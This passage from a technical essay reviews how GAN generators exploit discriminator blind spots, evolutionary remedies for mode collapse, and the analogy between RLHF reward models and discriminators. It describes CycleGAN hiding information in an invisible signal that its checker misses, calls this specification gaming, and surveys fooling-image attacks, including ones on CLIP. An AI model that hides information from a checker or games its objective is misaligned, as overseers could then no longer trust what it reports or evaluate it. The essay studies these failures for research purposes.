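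Arjovsky and Bottou warn against using an optimal discriminator, but in this case the optimal discriminator is the one that works. The results are compatible because bell curves extend over the whole line, so the real and generated distributions always overlap and no discriminator can separate them perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou also show that overlap alone does not make gradient training safe.

### Testing the match with relativism

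If discriminator collapse is relativism, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues propose, then what Watson and Pollack call perceived performance should diverge from performance on an external measure.

The discriminator's score is twice its accuracy against the current generator, so both rise together as the bad interval closes. The search has reached a local optimum, a common problem even when nothing else is changing.

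The generator's signal depends on whether the interval has closed. Suppose only the interval from −1 to 0.2 is still open. The generator scores better by putting more fakes inside it, so its mean at −1 moves right, away from the real mean at −2. This is relativism, because the generator's score improves while its distribution gets further from the data. Once the interval closes, $L$ is 1 wherever the generator puts its means. Good and bad generators then tie, as they do in disengagement, but here neither side has won.

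Discriminator collapse passes through relativism and ends in disengagement. By then the discriminator gives every sample the same score, so a better loss for the generator can't restore the signal. The discriminator itself has to change, as it did when Al-Dujaili and colleagues reran this model with evolving populations.

How often this happens in large networks is unclear. Li and colleagues leave the general case open, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe a breakdown on photographs of faces as "mode or discriminator collapse" without establishing which it was. The loss alone can't identify discriminator collapse, since $L$ is also 1 when the generator matches the data perfectly. Training new discriminators against the frozen generator would help distinguish the two. If they all stay near 50% accuracy, the generator has probably succeeded, but if one does clearly better, the old discriminator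 was stuck.

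## How generators exploit a discriminator's blind spots

When new discriminators all fail against a frozen generator, they may share a blind spot, a difference between good and bad outputs that a scoring model does not detect. The generator can then win the game even though its distribution is wrong.

### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

The proof that a GAN reproduces its data assumes a discriminator that can give any score to any point. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what changes if the discriminator has only $p$ adjustable weights. Draw $m$ samples from the data at random, and build a generator that outputs only these, each equally often. With very high probability, no discriminator of that size can tell this generator from the data by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$, provided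 that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In the simplest version of the objective, the margin is the discriminator's average score on real data minus its average score on fakes. The constant $c$ depends on details such as the range of the scores.

The proof has three steps.

1. Choose one discriminator before drawing the samples. Its average score on $m$ random samples is close to its average on all the data, and the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $\varepsilon^2 m$ grows.
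2. Discriminators with nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of them can stand in for all the others. The number of discriminators in the grid grows roughly like $(p/\varepsilon)^p$.
3. Add up the chances of a gap over the whole grid. The total is small once $\varepsilon^2 m$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of discriminators, which is about $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$.

In a toy case, a discriminator gives scores between 0 and 1 and has 20 weights that are each either on or off, so there are about a million possible discriminators. With 960 random samples, there is a 99% chance that every one of them gives the samples an average score within 0.1 of its average for all the data. Each further weight doubles the number of discriminators but requires only about 35 more samples.

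If a generator outputs only such a set, the discriminator can do little better than give every sample a score of ½, and against that discriminator every generator gets the same loss. Neither side can gain much by changing, so this is an approximate equilibrium. Low diversity can therefore persist even if training works perfectly, with none of the lag or bad minima that cause collapse through the training dynamics.

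More real data does not remove these blind spots, because they come from the discriminator's limited capacity. But a discriminator with unlimited capacity would make even a perfect generator look like a failure. Arora and colleagues consider two finite sets of samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian. An unlimited discriminator can score every point separately, so it can tell the two sets apart perfectly.

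The theorem allows a generator that draws a limited number of different 7s, but it gives no reason to expect one that draws no 7s at all. With a million weights, a margin of 0.1 and $c = 1$, $m$ is about 1.6 billion. Smaller sets may also fool the discriminator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Because the samples come from the data at random, they include every common mode in roughly the right proportion. Even the 960 samples in the toy case would contain about 96 of each digit. The generator loses rare variants, or most of the modes if the data have far more modes than $m$.

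### The birthday test

Nobody can count the distinct images among hundreds of thousands by eye, so Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, a generator with $N$ equally likely outputs will probably produce a duplicate within roughly $\sqrt{N}$ samples.

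1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Check by eye whether any pair shows practically the same image.
4. Repeat with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contain a duplicate, the generator has about $s^2$ distinct outputs, a number called its support.

The table gives some 2017 results, now of historical interest. ALI is a GAN that also trains an encoder, a network that maps images back to random inputs. The Stacked GAN was the best generator for CIFAR-10 at the time.

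| Generator and subject | Batch size at which half the batches contain a duplicate | Estimated support | Images in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | over 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |

Arora and Zhang also found duplicates in 90% of DCGAN's batches of 640 faces. Under the exact birthday formula, the batches of 400 imply about 115,000 equally likely faces and the batches of 640 imply about 89,000, so the two results are fairly consistent. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator had not simply memorised its data.

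Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's number of weights before levelling off, as one would expect if generators end up near the theorem's limit. But a larger discriminator also changes training in other ways. On stacked digits, the generators of Metz and colleagues covered far fewer modes against the smaller of two discriminators. The theorem doesn't explain that difference, because the data had only 1,000 modes, and $m$ is already in the hundreds of thousands for a discriminator with just a few hundred weights.

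The test can underestimate the number of distinct outputs when some are much more common than others. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate with 61% probability, and the estimated support is only about 400. Something like this happened with a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples had the same noise pattern. Arora and Zhang reply, fairly, that such unevenness is itself a failure, but the estimate is then no longer a count of distinct outputs.

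A generator with continuous random inputs can also produce infinitely many images, so the test result depends on what the viewer counts as a duplicate. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) calls the test rather restrictive for continuous data and adds that low diversity may come from too few random inputs to the generator. Arora and Zhang regard their estimates as upper bounds because the crude similarity measure in the automatic step can only err by missing duplicates, but a viewer who too readily judges two faces to be the same lowers the estimate.

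### Later measurements of diversity

*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) applied the birthday test to a new face generator and reported a diversity of three times the size of its training set, compared with 0.8 times for DCGAN. However, the new generator's training set had only 20,000 images, so its support was about 60,000, well below DCGAN's 160,000.

*Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) extends the low-support result to GANs with an encoder, including ALI, so ALI's better score does not come from an objective that rules out collapse.

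Later image GANs seem to lose mainly rare cases. According to *TopP&R* (2023), StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, mostly generates samples typical of most of its data and has difficulty producing rare ones. The theorem permits this kind of loss, but any model also has more difficulty learning cases when it has seen few examples of them.

Low diversity alone does not prove that a discriminator has a blind spot. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) measures diversity with the Vendi score, which works as an effective number of distinct images, so $n$ identical images score 1 and $n$ completely dissimilar ones score $n$. Across several benchmark datasets, real test images consistently scored higher than generated ones, including those from DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model that trains without a discriminator.

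Farnia and colleagues suspect that generated samples are less diverse than real ones because the training set is finite, but this can explain little of the gap on ImageNet. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score rises with the number of samples, so a training set shows less diversity than the distribution it came from. However, a generator that replayed ImageNet's 1.3 million training images at random would produce only about 150 repeated pairs in a batch of 20,000, the largest they scored, so its score should be close to that of fresh images. The models must therefore lose some diversity that the training set contains.

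### CycleGAN's hidden signal

A generator can also use a blind spot to satisfy a different part of its loss. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) report an example in CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one style to another without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph into a map, and another, $G$, does the reverse.

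The loss has two parts. The adversarial part uses two discriminators to check whether the generated maps and photographs look like real ones. The cycle-consistency part compares each photograph $x$ with $G(F(x))$, the photograph recovered from the map generated from it, and does the same for maps. This is meant to make the map show what the photograph shows.

An ordinary map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, such as the colour of the roofs, so it isn't enough to recover the photograph. Yet the recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the map, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty. $F$ had learned to encode the photograph in the map as a signal too faint to see, which $G$ had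 learned to decode.

Several tests support this reading. Adding noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the recovered photograph almost as much as noise of any strength did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG prevented recovery. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect, so the information was in the finest detail. Chu and colleagues also made two separate edits to the original photograph, each adding a tree at a different place in a grass field. Each edit changed the map slightly. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees.

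The cycle-consistency loss rewarded the signal, because information hidden in the map lowers the recovery error. The map discriminator should have penalised it, since real maps contain no such signal, but the signal was still there after 500 passes through the data. Chu and colleagues did not examine the discriminators, so it isn't clear whether the map discriminator failed to detect the signal or whether its penalty was too small to outweigh the reduction in cycle-consistency loss.

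The two generators also adapted to each other. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to find faint patterns that, when added to almost any map, made $G$ produce almost any photograph they chose. The patterns they needed became fainter as training went on, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to such signals. They therefore describe the training as a continual attack on $G$ in which $G$ may be cooperating. As a defence, they propose removing the need to hide information, for example by giving the map a fourth channel to carry the missing information openly.

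### Fooling images, by evolution and by gradient

Evolutionary search also finds blind spots. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that fixed classifiers would label with high confidence. They used one classifier for handwritten digits and another for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The search kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly mutated one of these images and replaced the current best in any class where the mutant scored higher.

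The experiments tried two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
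| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise most of these images. The direct ones looked like television static, and the indirect ones like abstract patterns, often with one feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, which gives each class a far larger region than real images occupy. A search can then move deep into that region without getting closer to a real image.

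A GAN's discriminator has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because it trains on the fakes. Nguyen and colleagues similarly added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class and trained a new classifier. For digits, this did not help even after 15 rounds, when a quarter of the training images were fooling images. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same encoding into the fooling class. It had learned to recognise the encoding, which may not help against other kinds of fooling images.

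Different classifiers share some of their blind spots. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, which has a different design. Even when the scores of three networks were averaged, evolution found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Several newly trained discriminators could therefore all classify a bad generator's samples as real.

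### What gradients add

Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images by gradient ascent, changing all the pixels in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence fastest. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and reached 99.99% confidence.

The gradient's advantage over random steps grows with the number of values to adjust, $n$. A small step along the gradient raises the score as much as any step of that length can. A random step of the same length typically changes the score by only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. That makes a random step about 28 times less effective for a digit image with 784 pixels and about 443 times less effective for an ImageNet image with 196,608 values. This fits the results for the direct encoding, which quickly succeeded on digits and mostly failed on ImageNet.

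The encoding also matters a great deal. With the indirect encoding, evolution reached a median of 88% on ImageNet in a quarter of the generations, without using a gradient. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many steps gradient ascent took or how many classes it succeeded for, so their results can't show how much faster gradient ascent is.

Gradients may also lead to different blind spots than evolutionary search does. Each of the three methods produced a visibly different kind of fooling image. Random mutation seems unlikely to find a signal like CycleGAN's, which was only a few brightness levels strong and matched to a decoder that was changing at the same time. However, Chu and colleagues did not try an evolutionary search.

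Withholding a model's gradient does not reliably protect it from attack. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes attacks on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. One attack uses gradient descent and needs CLIP's weights. Another needs only the scores, which it uses to evolve short codes that a separate, pretrained network turns into images. A GAN's generator has the advantages of both attacks, since it receives gradients and its network already shapes all the pixels together.

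### Is mode collapse specification gaming?

Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while missing its purpose. CycleGAN's hidden signal is a clear case, and Chu and colleagues say that the model learns to "cheat". Mode collapse is harder to classify, because the GAN objective depends on which discriminators are available.

With an ideal discriminator, the objective penalises a missing mode however good the samples are. On this view, mode collapse is a failure of optimisation rather than a loophole in the objective.

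This argument doesn't require an unlimited discriminator. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) point out in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that a discriminator only has to detect the wrong distributions its generator can produce. They designed discriminators for several families of generators. For a generator built from invertible layers, for example, a special discriminator with one more layer than the generator is enough. If the generator can reproduce the data and the best such discriminator detects little difference between the generated and real distributions, the two are close in Wasserstein distance, and the generator can't have dropped many modes. The generator in the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which outputs only $m$ points, falls outside such a family.

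Bai and colleagues conjecture that real GANs lack diversity because of poor optimisation. They mention, as informal evidence, that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's samples from the data. Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators did so without error. No discriminator of that size could do this at the equilibrium in the theorem.

The argument that mode collapse is gaming starts from the objective used in training, which depends on a finite discriminator that may not suit the generator. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how permissive that objective can be. It uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If 100 random bits become 200, the outputs include at most one in $2^{100}$ of all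 possible 200-bit strings, yet they pass every efficient test.

Chen and colleagues built neural generators whose outputs are far from the target distribution in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator of polynomial size can detect the difference, even one much larger and deeper than the generator. This holds even when another generator could match the target perfectly, so a training run that reached the best value of the objective might still have learned the wrong distribution. The result depends on a widely accepted but unproven cryptographic assumption. Chen and colleagues constructed their generators deliberately, so the result doesn't show that gradient training would ever find one.

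The evidence from new discriminators does not rule out gaming either. A discriminator may recognise fakes by flaws in their texture without detecting their lack of variety. To separate the two, one could train a discriminator to distinguish fresh real images from repeated draws out of a small fixed set of real images, then test it on new draws from both sources, which differ only in variety. If it fails even when the set is as small as the GAN's estimated support, the training objective, as the discriminator implements it, permits that much loss of diversity.

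In the theorem, the generator with few outputs comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value but never beats a generator that covers everything, so the objective allows low diversity but doesn't reward it. Something else has to push the generator towards low diversity, such as limited capacity or the dynamics of training. In CycleGAN, the objective itself rewarded hiding the photograph, because doing so lowered the loss below what an ordinary map allows.

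"Gaming" is therefore the wrong word for a generator that draws no 7s. Even a small discriminator can detect that omission once it has had time to adapt, so the objective in use penalises it. Omitting a rare variant is closer to gaming, because the discriminator may never detect it. But even that is more like an uncorrected error than an exploit, similar to the two parameters that stayed wrong under random light in the 2013 experiment by Li, Gauci and Groß.

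## Whether evolutionary remedies repair GAN training

If GANs fail for the same reasons as coevolving populations, remedies developed for coevolution should work on GANs too. The main ones are training whole populations instead of one network per side, and keeping past opponents so that training still penalizes old weaknesses. But a remedy can work for reasons unrelated to the failure it was meant to fix, so the most useful experiments remove one component at a time.

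### Random mutation in the toy model

Al-Dujaili and colleagues began with the toy model that pairs a two-interval discriminator with a mixture of two bell curves. They evolved ten generators and ten discriminators for 100 generations without gradients, varying them only by adding Gaussian noise with a step size of 1. They repeated each experiment 120 times and counted a run as a success if the best generator in the last generation was within 0.1 of the optimal one.

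When the generator's two means start in the same place, they receive the same gradient, so gradient training cannot separate them. The evolving populations usually recovered from such starts. They also escaped discriminator collapse. With the generator frozen at means of −1 and 2.5, gradient steps close a badly placed discriminator interval, but evolution found a nearly optimal discriminator.

Neither result depends on having many opponents. Noise moves the two means independently, so the first mutation separates them. The interval from −1 to 0.2 becomes more useful if its left end moves at least one unit to the left, which happens about one time in six when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single discriminator that tried random jumps and kept the improvements would also escape. The generator didn't change in this test. The toy model supports the view that small local steps cause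 the trap, but it provides little evidence about populations.

### A grid of GANs

For images, Al-Dujaili and colleagues used gradient steps again and spread the networks over a grid, in a system they called Lipizzaner. Each cell holds one generator and one discriminator, and the grid wraps around at the edges, so every cell has four neighbours. *Analyzing the Components of Distributed Coevolutionary GAN Training* (Toutouh, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2020) describes one training round in a cell as follows.

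1. Copy the neighbours' current networks. The cell now has five generators and five discriminators.
2. Score all 25 pairings on one batch of data. A network's fitness is its average loss against its five opponents.
3. Select a generator and a discriminator by tournament, which means drawing a few candidates at random and keeping the fittest.
4. Go through the training data batch by batch. For each batch, change the learning rate slightly at random, update the selected generator against a random one of the five discriminators, and update the selected discriminator against a random generator.
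5. Score all pairings again, replace the worst networks, and make the best generator and discriminator the cell's own. The neighbours copy these in the next round.

The final product is a mixture of the five generators in the best neighbourhood. The system changes the mixing proportions at random and keeps changes that improve a quality score such as FID.

The first image experiments used only a two-by-two grid. On handwritten digits, an ordinary GAN drew mostly 1s, 7s and 9s, while the grid's samples were more varied. On photographs of faces, an ordinary GAN collapsed and did not recover in ten more passes through the data. The grid avoided collapse in most experiments, and when it did collapse, it recovered after one pass. The evidence is sample pictures, without scores or a count of runs.

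The recovery is fast because the cell replaces a collapsed network, which scores badly, with a copy of a neighbour that still works. This replacement would help regardless of what caused the collapse.

Schmiedlechner and colleagues later measured the effect of grid size. On digits, FID improved as the grid grew from a single cell to 12 by 12. To match the computation of the largest grid, they also trained a single-cell GAN 2,880 times. The best of these runs had an FID of 22.5, worse than the worst run on an 8 by 8 grid (21.5). Failed runs explain little of this gap, because only 52 of the 2,880 scored above 70. However, they compared one generator with a mixture of five whose proportions the system had tuned, so the results cannot separate the benefits of coevolution from those of mixing.

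The results were less encouraging on faces, where average FID showed no statistically significant difference between a single cell (31.9), a 2 by 2 grid (30.3) and a 4 by 4 grid (30.6).

### Taking the grid apart

Toutouh and colleagues tested which parts of Lipizzaner matter by removing them. Each version used nine cells, trained on digits for the same number of steps, and mixed several generators at the end. They ran each version 30 times.

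| Version | Cells exchange networks | Selection by fitness | Mean FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Lipizzaner | Yes | Yes | 40.9 |
| Exchange only | Yes | No | 43.6 |
| Independent GANs | No | No | 51.2 |
| Selection only | No | Yes | 881.8 |

The independent GANs show the effect of mixing alone. Exchanging networks improves on that significantly, and in the version without selection, a neighbour's network is used only as an opponent. This is the best evidence from the grids that having a single opponent harms GAN training, as it harmed populations in the numbers game. Adding selection made no significant difference with nine cells but helped on larger grids. With 25 cells, the full system reached 28.7, compared with 39.1 for exchange alone.

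Selection without exchange failed in every run. Toutouh and colleagues think this was probably because a network's fitness depended on the quality of the opponents it met, so selection did not favour the better networks. That would be relativism, although they did not measure it directly. Ordinary GAN training avoids this danger because it does not select networks.

Costa, Lourenço and Machado (2019) met a similar problem when they evolved the layer structure of both networks in *Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks*. The generator's loss was too unstable to serve as fitness, so they ranked generators by FID, which relies on a separate pretrained network and doesn't depend on the current discriminators. Even with this outside measure, they claim only a partial solution to mode collapse.

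Exchange can also make the networks too similar. Toutouh and O'Reilly arranged the cells in a ring, where each cell copied from two neighbours instead of four. Good networks spread more slowly, and the population stayed more diverse. With nine cells, average FID on digits was 35.5 for the ring and 40.4 for the grid. The ring's advantage was no longer significant with 16 or 25 cells, and the ring had no advantage on faces.

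### Replacing the parents

Evolutionary algorithms differ in whether parents may survive alongside their offspring. Casas and Toutouh (2025), in *Multi-population GAN Training*, compared several rules, with 30 runs per setting. In each generation, they selected generators and discriminators as parents, paired copies of them at random and trained each pair for five epochs (passes through the data). Then they applied one of these rules:

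- Full replacement discards all the parents and keeps the best offspring.
- Elitism keeps the best networks from parents and offspring together.
- Tournament replacement also draws on both groups, but leaves more to chance.

A control group trained several pairs and regularly reshuffled the partners, without selection or replacement. Every method returned a single generator, so combining several generators cannot explain the differences. The table gives median results for populations of five, with five offspring per generation for the methods that produce them.

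| Method | Modes found, four clusters in a circle | Modes found, eight scattered clusters | FID on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 4 | 8 | 46.1 |
| Elitism | 2 | 5 | 50.2 |
| Tournament replacement | 1.5 | 8 | 48.5 |
| No selection | 1 | 8 | 46.6 |

Full replacement did best throughout, and elitism was the worst method on digits. Casas and Toutouh attribute elitism's poor result to premature convergence, in which a few early winners dominate the population and reduce its variety.

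Lost training is another possible cause. Under full replacement, every surviving network has just trained for five more epochs. Under elitism, a parent that scores better than its offspring survives unchanged, and the offspring's training is discarded. Total training also grew with the number of offspring. The best FID in the study, 44.1, came from full replacement with ten offspring, which received twice as much training as the version in the table.

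The control is harder to interpret. On four clusters it collapsed to a single mode even with seven pairs, so access to several opponents was not enough to prevent collapse. But its generators trained against one opponent at a time, for five epochs each, whereas Lipizzaner draws a new opponent for every batch. Five epochs may be long enough for a generator to specialise against one discriminator.

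On digits, the control beat both rules that let parents survive. Casas and Toutouh write that the control suffered from mode collapse, but they also report that every method produced all ten digits. Their measure of how evenly the digits appeared doesn't show whether the control collapsed. Some values are close to 2, but the differences between generated and real digit frequencies can add up to only about 1.8 when the real digits are roughly balanced.

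### Old opponents as tests

Elitism keeps old networks as parents, whereas the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew proposed for competitive coevolution in 1997, keeps past champions as opponents. New individuals have to do well against these champions as well as the current population. In Cartlidge's tennis example, a few stored opponents with fast reactions would still beat players who can only hit hard.

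Keeping old parents and keeping old opponents can have opposite effects. Under elitism, an old parent survives if it scores well against current opponents, which may preserve the specialisation that needs correcting. A stored opponent broadens the test even if it would make a poor parent. This could explain why discarding parents helped in one experiment while keeping old fakes helped in Thanh-Tung and Tran's, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

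*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) adapts fictitious play, an old learning rule from game theory, to store opponents for both networks. Each new discriminator trains against the average of all past generators, and each new generator against the average of all past discriminators.

In the two-mode game that starts with 90% A, best responses without memory alternate between A and B forever. With fictitious play, each generator still produces only one mode, but the responses don't switch at every step. The first four are all B, which lowers the average share of A to 18%, and the next nine are all A, which raises it to 71%. Ge and colleagues proved that the average converges to the data if both sides find exact best responses.

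The average generator can therefore be correct while every individual generator has collapsed. A user would have to keep many generators and draw samples from all of them. Storing them all also takes more and more memory, and Ge and colleagues kept only the last five networks in their experiments, so the guarantee no longer applies.

*Parallel Nash Memory* stores opponents more selectively. The method itself comes from evolutionary computation, where Oliehoek and others presented it at a conference in 2006. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, applied it to GANs. One of them was Groß, who had also helped to develop Turing Learning. The method works like this:

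1. Start with one generator and one discriminator.
2. Train a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators.
3. If the new networks beat these mixtures, store them and score them against every stored opponent. The scores form a table with a row for each generator and a column for each discriminator.
4. Calculate the equilibrium of this table, which is a pair of mixtures that neither side can improve on using the stored networks. These become the current mixtures.
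5. Repeat from step 2.

Fictitious play gives all past networks equal weight, while this method can give a useless network no weight. But it keeps every network, so an old generator can return to the mixture if the discriminators become vulnerable to it again.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional data with 9 or 16 clusters. It captured every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. For nine randomly placed clusters, the whole mixture had 1,463 adjustable weights and the ordinary GAN had 7,653, so total size does not explain the mixture's success. They then trained new networks to exploit the finished solutions. Even large networks gained almost nothing against the mixture, while small ones could exploit the ordinary GAN.

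The method did not stop the generators from narrowing. They covered some clusters only partly, and slowing their learning filled in these clusters but also produced stray samples outside the clusters. In principle, adding more generators would bring the mixture closer to the data even if each one produced only a single point. Like fictitious play, this repairs the output by combining narrow generators instead of training one generator to cover all the modes.

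Memory may not explain all of the improvement. Oliehoek and colleagues found that their discriminators overfitted, so they also trained them to reject random points scattered around the data. This teaches a discriminator to reject regions that no current generator uses, which is also what stored fakes are meant to do. The researchers did not test the method on images.

The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) places such methods in a wider family that looks for an equilibrium between mixtures of networks. Research on populations continues, for example in *Population-Based Multi-Objective Training of Discriminators for Semi-Supervised GANs* (2026), which evolves a varied set of discriminators that must both classify labelled data and detect fakes.

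### Repairing a single pair

The strongest competing remedy uses no population and no stored opponents. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, trained one generator against one discriminator with two changes. They used the paired loss, which compares each fake with a real sample, and they penalised the slope of the discriminator's score at both real and generated images. (Mescheder and colleagues had shown that a penalty at the real images damps the circling between the two networks near a solution.)

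They tested each part on the 1,000 modes of stacked digits, using a small network.

| Loss | Penalty on the slope | Modes seen | Divergence | Equivalent number of equally common modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Real and generated images | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |
| Standard | Real and generated images | 693 | 0.927 | 396 |
| Paired | Real images only | Training diverged | – | – |
| Standard | Real images only | Training diverged | – | – |

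The two changes fix different problems. Training broke down under both losses when the penalty applied only at real images, and changing its strength by a factor of 1,000 did not help the paired version. The convergence proof applies near the solution, but fakes produced early in training lie far from the data. A powerful discriminator can be flat at every real image and still become extremely steep at the fakes, which is what happened. Penalising the slope at the fakes prevented this.

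However, stable training alone did not preserve all the modes. With both penalties, the standard loss still missed 307 modes, and only the paired loss recovered every mode. This fits the bad minima that Sun and colleagues found in the standard loss, and it supports treating instability and missing modes as separate failures.

A larger version of the network covered all 1,000 modes with a divergence of 0.029, the same as 971 equally common modes would give. Huang and colleagues list 940 modes and a divergence of 0.42 for StyleGAN2. Comparisons between papers need care, because Huang and colleagues list only 99 modes for DCGAN, while Mangalam and Garg report 850 for a GAN of the same name.

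Photographs remain harder to cover. Coverage can be measured by recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. On faces, the GAN from Huang and colleagues had a recall of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, its recall was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models reach. Huang and colleagues have not tested their GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. Covering 1,000 equally common combinations of digits is also weak evidence that it covers rare cases, whose absence a discriminator of limited size may never detect.

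### What remains of the analogy

Huang and colleagues covered all 1,000 modes with a single generator and discriminator by changing the loss. This rules out the strongest evolutionary diagnosis, that GANs lose modes because each network has only one opponent. The lack of a population may make collapse more likely, but it cannot be sufficient to cause it.

The grid results are still relevant because varied opponents clearly helped GANs trained with the standard loss, as the comparison with focusing predicts. Varied opponents can work on the same failure as the paired loss by making it harder for a generator to specialise, whereas the paired loss removes the traps it falls into. The success of the paired loss shows that varied opponents are unnecessary in this case, but it doesn't show that generators never specialise.

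The paired loss doesn't involve populations, but it also has a counterpart in coevolution. Miconi and Channon fixed disengagement by changing which results counted as victories, without adding opponents. For GANs, too, changing the scoring has so far worked better than changing the set of competing networks. Evolutionary work on scoring is probably a better source of ideas for GAN design than work on maintaining diverse populations.

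The parallel with relativism looks stronger in these experiments than it did in discriminator collapse. Selecting networks by their scores against each other ruined isolated populations, and Costa and colleagues abandoned the generator's loss as a measure of fitness. In both cases, success against the current opponent was a poor guide to quality, as one would expect from the numbers game.

A direct comparison is missing. The grid experiments used the standard loss, mostly on digits with ten modes, and even the weaker methods of Casas and Toutouh covered all ten. Running Lipizzaner on stacked digits with both losses, and training a single generator-discriminator pair with the same total computation, would show whether a population still helps when the loss no longer traps the generator.

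## How a reward model resembles a discriminator

Like a GAN, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains one network on another network's scores. The policy, usually a language model, responds to prompts, and a reward model scores its responses. The policy corresponds to the generator and the reward model to the discriminator. Under certain conditions, a reward model and a discriminator learn the same function, but RLHF as usually practised doesn't meet those conditions.

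### RLHF step by step

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the standard procedure in three stages.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses written by people.
2. Collect preference pairs, meaning two responses to the same prompt and a person's choice between them. Train a reward model $r$ to give the chosen response the higher score. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
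3. Let the policy respond to new prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model from stage 1, the reference policy.

The second stage relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, then

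$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If one response scores 2 points more than the other, the model predicts that people prefer it 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 when they do and 2.13 when they don't. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. This is also the form of the paired GAN loss, with the real sample in place of the chosen response and the fake in place of the rejected one.

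The policy in the third stage maximises an objective that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also give as standard:

$$\max_\pi \; \operatorname*{mean}_{y \sim \pi} r(y) \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the reference policy are penalized.

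### The link through imitation learning

The formal connection between rewards and discriminators comes from imitation learning, which uses recordings of an expert's behaviour to train a policy to act like the expert. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than every other policy, then trains a policy to minimize that cost. This approach is slow because each change to the cost function requires another round of reinforcement learning.

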